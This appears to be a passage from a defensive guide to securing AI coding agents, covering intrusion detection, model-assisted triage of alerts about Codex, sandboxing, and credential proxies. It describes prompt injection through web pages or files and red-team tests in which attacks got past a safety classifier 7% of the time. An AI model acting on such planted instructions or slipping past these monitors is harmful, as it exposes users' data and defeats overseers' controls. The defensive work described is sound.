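A person can review the remaining commands if they cause only a few prompts a session, but if they cause dozens, a model will probably review them more reliably. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users check the agent's actions themselves.

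### Detecting intruders

An intruder can use any program on the machine and doesn't have to go through an agent's permission system. A company-wide allow-list is rarely practical, but an allow-list can work on a server with one fixed job, where an unfamiliar program is unusual enough to justify an alert.

Elsewhere, the security team should work out how many alerts it can investigate each day and widen its signatures only within that limit. A learned detector can catch some respelled commands that the signatures miss. Since neither method is good at catching substitute commands, the team should also monitor effects, such as access to a confidential file or a connection to an unfamiliar server, and keep the records for later searches.

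Coding agents complicate this work because their ordinary activity can look like an intrusion. When a monitoring tool reports something unusual from Codex, OpenAI uses a model to compare the alert with the agent's logs, which include the user's request, the approval decisions and the results of each action. The model sends its analysis to the security team, which can use it to distinguish expected behaviour or a mistake from something more serious.

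### Containing an agent that may follow hostile instructions

An agent may read a web page or file that contains an attacker's instructions and act on them. The attacker can then choose the wording of the commands, so whoever configures the agent should assume it will try any command, and should decide what it can read, change and contact.

Reviewers are useful but shouldn't be the only barrier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases built to make it fail. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of them, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one miss. In a separate test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the result is weak evidence of how much the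 classifier contributed. The attacks were also optimised against an older model, and an attacker who adapted them to the current ones might do better.

The agent should therefore run inside a container or virtual machine that holds only the files it needs. Claude Code's own sandbox covers shell commands but not its file tools or the external tools it starts, and Anthropic says it isn't enough for fully unattended work. The sandbox configuration should block retries outside the sandbox, stop if the sandbox can't start, and allow connections only to the servers the task requires.

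Credentials should stay outside the agent's environment wherever possible. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy holds the user's GitHub credential and checks, for example, that the agent pushes only to the configured branch. This gives the agent narrower access than allowing all of GitHub, and the check doesn't depend on how the agent words the command.

Tasks that need both secrets and internet access can sometimes run in stages. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex provides secrets and a network connection during setup, then removes the secrets before the agent starts and keeps the agent offline by default. If an agent must have private data and a way to send data out at the same time, a person should check any data before it leaves the container.
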